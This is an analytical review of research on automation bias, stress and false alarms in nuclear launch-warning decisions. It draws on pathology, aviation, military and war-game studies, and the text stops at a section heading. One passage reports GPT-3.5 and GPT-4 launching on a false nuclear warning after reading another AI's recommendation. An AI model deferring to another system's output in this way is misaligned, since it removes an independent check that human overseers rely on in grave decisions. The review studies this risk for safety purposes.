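A deadline's effect may depend on which step it cuts short. If the advice arrives first and is slow to check, people under pressure will probably skip the check. If they can quickly see the answer for themselves, or if the advice takes time to read, they may ignore the advice instead. A president receiving a missile warning is closer to the first situation, because the assessment arrives ready-made and there is no quick way to verify it. A watch officer with satellite and radar displays side by side may be closer to the second.

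Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they judged half the images under a time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

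The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the assisted judgments, the experts changed a correct answer to an incorrect one when the AI's estimate was wrong. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the experts' final estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure.

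Time pressure also increased the AI's influence. A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and that the AI's influence was greater under time pressure than without it. Moving halfway is sensible rather than biased if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgment. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

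The 7% and the students' 65% measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues divided the reversals by all assisted judgments, including those where the AI was right, while Skitka counted only the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction. Experts' estimates of tumour cells also vary a good deal, so some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

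More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. If the same is true of warning officers, an officer who reports "high confidence" may be confident partly because they agree with the machine.

Other medical studies found similar benefits and harms. BrainFacts reports a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely.

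### From the cockpit to missile warning

These experiments most closely resemble the work of the first people in the warning chain, who monitor displays while doing other duties. The experiments cannot measure how much a president would trust the officers giving the briefing.

The students saw events more than once a minute, and the aid was usually right about them. Missile warning satellites correctly report test and space launches throughout the year, but every report of a nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer may have learned to believe the system when it reports a launch and to doubt it when it reports an attack. No student in these experiments faced a type of alarm that had always been false, so the results cannot show whether an officer would believe or doubt a report of an attack.

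Checking the aid was also easier in the laboratory. The students knew their gauges were always accurate, so following the aid when it contradicted them was clearly a mistake. A warning officer has no such standard, because radars can fail too.

Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Fear of starting a war might make an officer check more carefully, or it might leave the officer less attention for checking. The pilot and pathology studies show that professional training is not enough to prevent these errors. But the rates of 41% and 65% come from students who were also operating a joystick, so they are not estimates of how often a warning officer would make the same mistakes.

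## Experiments, surveys and war games set in military and nuclear crises

Tests of automation bias that use cockpit gauges or images of tumour cells differ greatly from a missile warning. A few researchers have run the same kind of test in a military setting, where the automated advice concerns an enemy and following it can mean killing people. The test closest to a missile warning comes from an undergraduate thesis about a false warning of nuclear attack.

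### A false warning from an adviser that had always been right

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises the thesis, which reports an experiment with 113 people. Each participant read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to study 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

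Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment from an AI decision-support system. Burga led them to believe that it was a language model trained on military data, but had manipulated its answers. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was right all four times for one group but failed once for the other, when it rated a clearly low-risk crisis as very high-risk.

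In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among the people whose AI had always been right, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail.

These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11 launches in the first group, 3 in the second and 4 in the third. The difference is statistically significant but depends on very few people. If three of the eleven had not launched, the first group's rate would have been 23% instead of 31%.

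The AI's warning should have carried little weight, because the AI had no evidence beyond the 25 indicators that participants could also see. But participants had only about four seconds for each indicator, and the AI's four correct forecasts gave them some reason to think it read the indicators better than they did. It was reasonable to consider the warning, but four correct forecasts are very weak grounds for a nuclear first strike.

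Burga estimates that participants tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61%. To reach 61%, someone who read the indicators as a 20% risk would have had to move their estimate almost nine-tenths of the way to the AI's figure. Those who launched therefore probably set their own reading aside or simply obeyed the recommendation.

A threshold of 61% also implies that a mistaken first strike is only about one and a half times as bad as failing to pre-empt a real attack. A president would probably demand far more certainty, and an AI estimate of 67% would then change fewer decisions. No sensor had reported a missile when the participants decided whether to attack, so the experiment resembles acting on an intelligence forecast more than launching on warning.

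Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and the thesis has not gone through peer review. Burga says the true effect could be smaller, because leaders might make more effort when the stakes are real and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read, and its operators might have seen it perform well for years instead of four times. A survey also lacks the stress of a real launch decision, which other researchers have tried to recreate in virtual reality.

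Burga also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. But the results show how a second AI could fail as a check on the first. If it reads the first system's answer before giving its own, its agreement may add no evidence. Burga recommends running such systems in parallel, with different training and no access to each other's output.

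### Seeing the machine fail

The participants who had seen one AI failure launched about as often as those with no AI, and the AI's 67% risk estimate did not significantly raise their own estimates. Burga suggests showing operators simulated failures in training. This would cost little, and it fits a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The review found that people made more errors of automation bias with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

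But the experiment cannot show that these participants had learned to tell good advice from bad. The AI's warning in the fifth crisis was wrong, so anyone who had decided to always ignore the AI would have done just as well. A fuller test would add a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were hard to read. If people ignored the AI then too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion, which could lead to a missed warning in a real system.

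Some of the lost trust was also reasonable, since an AI that has failed once in four attempts should be trusted less than one that has never failed. Participants saw the AI exaggerate a low risk, and the test came within minutes and used the same kind of error. In practice, an officer might see a simulated failure in training, then years of correct reports, and then a very different kind of error. Burga did not test whether the effect would last that long or carry over to other kinds of error.

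### Deference to machines or to advice

No group in Burga's experiment received the same warning from a human expert. Participants might have followed a confident analyst just as often, and in that case the experiment would have measured deference to advice in general.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from one of the two advisers and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in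 testing.

People changed their answers more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Since people did not always favor the AI, a human analyst might well have persuaded some of Burga's participants too. This matters for a president, who would hear a missile warning from a senior officer with long experience.

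How often people switched their answers after AI advice also depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, rising to a peak of 25% for those with moderate scores and falling to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

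Switching was sometimes reasonable, however, because some of the advice was correct and most participants needed help. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system. The curve therefore shows how easily people change their minds, and only part of that is automation bias.

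There is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice, and at the times they switched from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and less complete information. Either difference, or both, may have caused the increase.

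### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

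| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The table gives two different rates for following wrong advice because the denominators differ. Judging by the counts, 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The estimates of 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex. They are the better measure of how often people follow wrong advice. They are roughly twice the raw rates because about half of the advice was wrong.

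These estimates may understate the influence of wrong advice. Some participants had already misidentified the aircraft, so the AI's wrong advice matched their answer and could not overturn a correct one. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%. If each group was as accurate in the timed rounds, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. These rough figures suggest that the cadets' advantage was at least as large as the published estimates imply.

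The 45% figure for algorithm aversion is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted aversion whenever a participant did not switch answers after correct advice, even if the participant had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. About half of the advice was correct, so a group that agreed with every correct recommendation from the start would have scored about 50% for aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it. The figures therefore do not show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and civilians distrusted the AI equally.

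It is not clear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues point to their military education, which includes training in AI, and the cadets did score higher on AI background. Yet in the statistical model, neither AI background nor success during practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. But people's expectations of AI may have changed in those years, and the cadets may have been especially careful because their course director had invited them to take the test.

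The cadets switched their identifications nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, and whether it was human or AI made no significant difference. A warning officer should likewise give less weight to a new or faulty radar than to one with a long record. However, the task could reveal only errors of commission. Participants always made their own identification first, so the AI's silence could not cause them to miss an aircraft.

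### Soldiers and officers who doubt the machine

Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI targeting system in military use. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion decreased and participants evaluated them more thoughtfully.

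This seems to contradict Burga's result, but the harm that acting would cause may explain much of the difference. A soldier who rejects a strike that would kill many civilians may fully believe the AI's identification of the target and still think the strike is wrong. Rejecting it would then be a moral judgment or a demand for more certainty. It would count as algorithm aversion only if the AI's advice was better than the soldier's own judgment. People who control nuclear weapons would have even more reason to hesitate, so Burga's 31% probably overstates how readily they would launch.

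Such reluctance mainly protects the final decision. A watch officer who passes an assessment up the chain of command does not order a strike and may feel much less reluctant. The officer's error could still reach a president as a "high confidence" warning.

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more senior officers, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI for strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of a described system and measures how much each feature changes people's answers. The officers' trust depended on a specific set of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

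Lushenko has also studied, in an experiment, whether service members would work with AI on the battlefield. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* explains that the experiment varied nine features, covering how forces would use the technology, for what outcomes and with what oversight. In a Brookings commentary, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an enemy of similar strength.

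Officers who express doubts about AI may still follow it, as the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment did with their aid. The evidence from military tasks is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's large sample, people with the least trust in AI were less likely to switch to its answer, but in the West Point comparison trust did not predict who followed wrong advice. Lushenko's surveys can help a military decide what testing and oversight its officers would expect, but they cannot show whether an officer with three minutes to assess a warning would look at the radar data.

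### A simulated crisis played in groups

Burga and the aircraft studies tested people individually, whereas several people discuss a serious missile warning. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop where groups worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, ran the workshop, and participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. The simulation was an early prototype. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) report testing it with experts between October 2024 and February 2025.

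Each group played the same crisis three times. In the first round, the groups had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions. The third kept these and added warnings about points where bias might affect the groups' decisions, without recommending what to do. Any improvement in the third round would be hard to attribute to the warnings, because every group had already played the crisis twice.

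Pogrebna and Paul report what participants observed and said, and give no error rates. They mainly found that participants trusted AI selectively. When its output matched a group's expectations, the group treated it as support. One participant recalled that "it confirmed what we were already thinking". When the output contradicted the group, members tended to set it aside instead of asking how the system had reached it. But participants expected that people who were unsure of their own view might rely heavily on the AI.

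That exception may help explain why Burga's participants followed the AI even when the indicators contradicted it. Most were not experts, the crisis was fictional, and they had no colleagues to consult. A president or a NORAD commander would usually have firm opinions about the other side before any warning arrived.

It is right to trust some warnings more than others, because a warning is more credible when there was already good reason to expect an attack. But it is a mistake to check only the surprising ones. In a grave crisis, when many officers expect an attack, they might barely check a false alarm.

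Participants also discussed a danger that the experiments did not cover. If an AI gave a low probability of conflict, leaders might take greater risks because they believed they could still control the crisis. A test that looks only at how people respond to warnings would miss this form of automation bias.

The group discussions did not reliably correct individual errors. Many groups argued openly, but participants tended to defer to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. Once a provisional consensus had formed, participants felt social pressure not to reopen it. On a missile warning conference, a junior officer who doubts the data might have only minutes to say so in front of senior commanders. The commanders could make this easier by asking each warning team for its assessment before giving their own.

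### Language models in place of expert players

Experts are hard to recruit for war games, so researchers have tried using language models as players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared teams of experts with teams simulated by language models in a game about a US-China conflict. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

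The result also varied by model. How aggressive the models were and how many actions they chose depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or asked directly for a team's decision. The simulated players hardly interacted, and the models could not account for the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

Newer models may imitate experts more closely. But to stand in for officers in research on automation bias, a model would have to make the same mistakes as they do, at a similar rate. In Burga's results, GPT-3.5 launched on the false warning almost three times as often as people in the same condition.

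Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of people and models, not how experts treat a model's advice. To study that, researchers could give some expert teams a true warning and others a false one, vary whether the warning came from an AI or a human analyst, and record what each team checked before deciding. This game would supply the human comparison missing from Burga's experiment. Including true warnings would also show whether teams that resisted the false ones were judging the evidence or refusing to believe any warning.

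## Judgment under acute stress and deadlines of minutes

Participants in the experiments described so far risked only a poor score. A president told that missiles were coming would probably be frightened and would have about seven minutes to decide. Fear and haste affect judgment even without advice from a machine, so some mistakes that look like automation bias might be just as common if the same report came from a human observer.

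### What fear does and what a deadline does

Keinan's *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987) tested the effects of fear without a time limit. 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer that tracked which answers they looked at, some of them under the threat of electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to choose an answer before looking at all the alternatives, and they searched the alternatives less systematically. How students searched was related to how many problems they got right. Whether the threatened students believed they could control the shocks made no difference.

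A frightened person may therefore stop looking before time runs out. Giving a president more time would help less than expected unless someone made sure the president used it.

Later experiments usually found small effects. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 datasets with 1,829 participants who made risky choices after a stressful or neutral experience. Stressed participants took more risks and made worse decisions, with a standardised difference of 0.17. A randomly chosen stressed participant would do worse than a randomly chosen calm one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where chasing rewards was a losing strategy, and close to zero in the others.

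Stress also makes it harder to handle several pieces of information at once. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, a meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), found that stress reduced working memory, the ability to hold several facts in mind, by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between tasks or rules by about 0.3. A president needs both abilities to keep track of the satellite report, the missing radar report and the strike options.

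Experimenters can only use mild stressors, so news of a nuclear attack could affect judgment much more than these stressors do, or less among officers who have practised for years.

Stress can also push people towards habit. In a small experiment, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) taught participants which actions would earn them which foods, then let them eat one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Calm participants stopped choosing the action that earned that food, while stressed participants tended to keep choosing it. If a president's only rehearsals have involved picking a strike from a list, stress would make the president more likely to pick one.

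Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, found that people facing tight deadlines first work faster, then look only at the information they consider most important, and finally switch to a simpler method. Their computer simulations suggest that switching is often sensible, because a simple rule followed to the end can give better results than a thorough method cut off halfway.

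This is a good argument for deciding on a simple rule before any crisis, such as never launching without dual phenomenology. That rule takes seconds to apply, but it would rule out a launch if the attack had destroyed the radars, so a government that adopted it would have to accept that risk.

### When experts can trust a first impression

Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that the fast, intuitive reactions that helped our ancestors survive dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions. Research on experts gives some reason to believe that fast thinking is not always bad.

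In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. Most of the commanders had considered only one course of action, although the researchers had expected them to compare at least two. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, the commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, which brings to mind a typical response, and then imagines carrying out that response in the building at hand. The commander gives the order if the response would work, and otherwise adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible one.

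These commanders stopped early by Keinan's measure. Keinan's students did worse when they stopped early because they had no experience that would bring the right answer to mind first. But a commander with twenty years of firefighting experience may lose little by stopping at the first workable idea, and may be able to act before a floor collapses.

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein documented its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without both, someone can feel just as certain and be wrong, so Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as evidence that an intuition is good.

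Parts of a warning officer's job meet these conditions. Officers see many test and space launches and usually find out what each one was. An officer who feels that a heat signal "doesn't look like a missile" may be drawing on hundreds of earlier signals. But that officer has no such experience of a nuclear attack. Exercises can provide practice, but their writers decide what the simulated attack looks like, and a real enemy would try to make its attack look different.

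Deciding whether to launch meets neither condition, because no president has made that decision after a missile warning and learned from the result. A president could still use Klein's method, recognising the situation as "another Pearl Harbor" or "another computer fault" and imagining what would follow. But those comparisons would come from history books and briefings, and nobody has seen how a nuclear exchange unfolds.

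Experts can also stray outside their expertise. An officer who is excellent at reading satellite data may add, with equal confidence, that the other side would never attack this week. Whoever takes the briefing needs to separate that prediction from the officer's reading of the data.

Some leaders will be harder to correct than others. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists four biases that affect nuclear leaders:

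- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long or difficult a task will be
- the illusion of validity, which is unjustified confidence in one's own judgment
- the prominence effect, which is letting the single most important consideration decide the matter

McDermott argues that leaders of newer nuclear powers often head personalistic regimes, where institutions and public opinion do less to restrain these tendencies. Advisers in such regimes may also have good reason to fear contradicting the leader, no matter how much time they have.

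### What the US Navy tried

The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its researchers studied warship command teams, who may have a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

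The programme focused mainly on better displays and better training. Studies of naval officers found that, much like Klein's fire commanders, they spent most of their effort working out what was happening and seldom compared several responses. They matched a contact to a familiar type or, when the evidence conflicted, built a story to explain it. The designers therefore developed an experimental display to support this reasoning. It showed how an aircraft's height, speed and course had changed, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings. It also set out the evidence for and against the possible explanations for the aircraft's behaviour.

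In simulated encounters, pairs of senior officers who used the display were better at taking defensive steps in time and spent less time asking colleagues for basic facts. This fits the findings on working memory, since the screen showed information that a stressed person might forget. A missile warning display could similarly show when each radar should have detected the missiles and whether it has, so that an officer would not have to notice a missing report unprompted.

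Stress can also narrow attention within a team. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) found that people under stress thought less about the team and more about their own task, which made teams perform worse. A watch officer under stress might read the satellite screen correctly but forget to tell anyone that the radar had detected nothing.

One TADMUS course taught teams to recognise signs of stress in each other and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Entin and Serfaty (1999) found that teams who took it improved and did better than teams who did not. Another TADMUS method, stress exposure training, first explains what stress does, then teaches coping skills, and finally has people practise under gradually increasing pressure.

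Warning crews could use all of this, because they work in stable teams and can repeat a drill until they improve. A president would find it much harder, with little time to train and perhaps with advisers who had never practised together. Good results in naval simulators may not carry over fully even to warning crews, because a warship's crew knows far more about real aircraft than anyone knows about real nuclear attacks.

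### A president's decision in virtual reality

Political scientist Sharon Weiner and nuclear disarmament researcher Moritz Kütt tried to reproduce some of the stress of the president's decision in a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit. The participant is sworn in as president, then learns that early-warning systems have detected missiles heading for the United States, and must decide before the attack destroys the US land-based missiles. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the crisis lasts 15 minutes and the available strikes are expected to kill 5 to 45 million people.

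Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to the Program on Science and Global Security at Princeton University, which helped develop the simulation. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. According to the programme's announcement of a seminar by the two researchers, the work consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, and the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally during an incoming strike.

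Press accounts have said that 79 people took part and that 90% of them, or about 71, chose to retaliate. These figures are hard to confirm. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, but its public description gives no number of participants, breakdown of choices or related publication. The transcripts had a release date of 1 December 2025, so other researchers should now be able to count the choices.

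The researchers' public remarks suggest that most participants chose to retaliate, but they differ on how many. In December 2021, Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond", according to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, says in its introduction that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Two-thirds of the 79 participants would be about 53 people, 18 fewer than the press figure. The two figures may cover different groups of participants or count different responses. Until someone publishes the counts, it is safer to say that most participants retaliated than to cite either percentage.

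Even with an exact figure for how many people launched, we could not tell how many did so because of stress without a comparison with people who faced the same crisis calmly and without a deadline. The seminar announcement does not specify what the experiment varied. A launch was also not necessarily irrational for someone who was sure enough that the attack was real.

The interviews may therefore be more useful than the count. Weiner told the Guardian, in the article that ISPR reproduces, that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. According to Riles, Weiner found that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. If so, many participants may have felt the country had to use its missiles or lose them, even though its submarines could still retaliate.

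### Leaving "do not launch" off the list

Participants in the simulation saw three options, and most picked one of them. A president can always refuse to launch, but advisers may not present that option, and a frightened person who stops looking for alternatives early may not think of it.

Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people decided against launching when they saw that option, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the lowest death toll. Weiner concludes that people who wanted to hold fire lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option that was not listed.

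A simpler explanation for at least some of these respondents is that people who answer a survey usually assume they must choose one of the answers shown. They may have thought of not launching and concluded that the question did not allow it. A president has no reason to assume this, though a card listing only strikes could create a similar impression that the advisers expect a strike. The article gives no percentages, and the fuller study, by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and two co-authors, was in manuscript in early 2026.

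In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) examine a related question, whether offering a second nuclear option changes how many people will accept a nuclear strike. They surveyed 2,957 American adults about a fictional ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. In most versions, a nuclear strike would end the war at once and save all the American troops who would otherwise die. Half the participants first chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. For the other half, the strike would kill 2 million. Everyone then chose again with both strikes available.

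| | Saw the smaller strike first | Saw the larger strike first |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: the strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Second choice: 100,000 deaths | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Second choice: 2 million deaths | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second choice: either strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among people who first saw the larger strike, adding the smaller one raised support for using nuclear weapons from 27.6% to 40.0%. The increase came mainly from 169 people, about a fifth of those who initially preferred the ground war. One of them called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

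Part of this increase is consistent with stable preferences. A person may refuse to kill 2 million civilians to save 20,000 soldiers but accept killing 100,000, and could not express that in the first question. The last row of the table is better evidence that presentation matters. By the second choice, both groups had the same three options, yet support for a nuclear strike was nearly eight percentage points higher among people who had seen the larger strike first. With well over a thousand people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

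Adding the worse strike had almost no effect on people who had started with the smaller one. Support for the smaller strike fell slightly, because some people moved to the larger strike and others went back to the ground war. Slovic and colleagues had predicted a decoy effect in this group, in which an inferior option makes another look better. Scientific American also explained the study's findings by the decoy effect before the study appeared, but the published results do not support that explanation.

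The number of American lives at risk mattered more than the list of options. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when the predicted toll was 40,000. Even when 100 soldiers would die, more than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike. People who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty, were much more willing to use nuclear weapons.

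The study did not involve a missile warning, and its procedure did nothing to frighten or hurry the participants. Its results are therefore more relevant to a president considering nuclear first use in a long war, who would have time for advice. Daniel Post, a co-author of the study and former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, says in NTI's *Risky Business* that in such a case procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. He sees little benefit in sole presidential authority when a decision is not urgent.

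An incoming attack leaves no time for that, so changes to the briefing matter more. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. They also want checklists, independent challenges to the advice, and deliberate delays that allow slower thought.

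The change to the page is easy to make and would be worthwhile even if Weiner's survey overstates the effect. "Pause and verify" would need the launch deadline printed beside it. Delays are harder to justify as a general rule. A delay gives the president new evidence if it lasts until the radars can report, but otherwise using up two of seven minutes may leave a frightened person more hurried at the end.

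In October 2026, Slovic and Lin extended these concerns to current AI systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argued that such systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, accelerating escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

Research on stress and deadlines most strongly supports the concern about too much information. Hurried people look at only part of the information they have, and frightened people stop looking early, so a longer briefing could leave a president relying on whatever came first. AI could either reduce or increase the time available for a decision. It might shorten a crisis by helping both sides act faster, but it would not change a missile's flight time, so software that helped officers check a warning in two minutes instead of four would give the president more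 time to think.

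## What frequent false alarms do to the people who receive them

Officers who watch for missiles deal with many more harmless signals than a president hears about. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of alarms may respond to the next one slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue when alarms are very frequent.

A slow response to an alarm can be sensible. If only one alarm in ten has been true, a person should take the next one less seriously than if nine in ten had been. A slow response can also come from habit, if the person silences alarms without looking and would keep doing so after engineers had fixed the fault. Or the person may be exhausted, or have more alarms than anyone could handle, so that even true ones go unanswered. Someone who is sensibly discounting alarms will respond to better evidence, but changing a habit requires retraining, and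 relieving overload requires fewer alarms or more staff.

### Answering only some of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true. The others answered all or none.

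Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor policy if the alarms all look alike, though it may feel like a fair compromise. The better of two simple rules, answering every alarm or ignoring them all, always does at least as well as answering some at random. When a quarter of the alarms are true, a student who answers a random quarter makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a real emergency would be terrible, the student should answer every alarm.

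Some of the students may have had better reasons for being selective, since skipping a minor alarm at a busy moment can be reasonable. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same students, found that their responses varied somewhat with how critical the alarm was and how hard their main task was.

As false alarms become more common, people's responses may slow suddenly instead of gradually. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), described in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were still quick when 39% of alarms were true, but slow when only 25% were. In extreme cases operators stop responding altogether, according to Breznitz (1984), as cited in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014).

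### When people can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people, who handled an alarm alongside other tasks. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most people ignored many of them.

In the second experiment, participants could look up the data behind the alarm, and they ignored far fewer alarms. Checking took time away from another task. The improvement depended on how much other work people had, but not on how much effort a check required.

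This suggests the people in the first experiment were mostly coping with alarms they could not verify. If they had simply formed a habit of ignoring alarms, the chance to check should have made less difference. Whether people can check alarms may also explain why some experiments find a strong cry-wolf effect and others find hardly any.

Checking helps only while there is time for it. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1972 study by Duncan in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. Following the most likely explanation and checking selected readings was a skilled way to work, but it left some alarms unattended.

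Manzey and colleagues cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents and incidents in aviation and process control to inappropriate responses to alarms. Students in an experiment have not lived with an alarm for years, as nurses and air traffic controllers have, so the experiments are better evidence about sensible discounting of alarms than about long-standing habits or exhaustion.

### What people do when the alarm is silent

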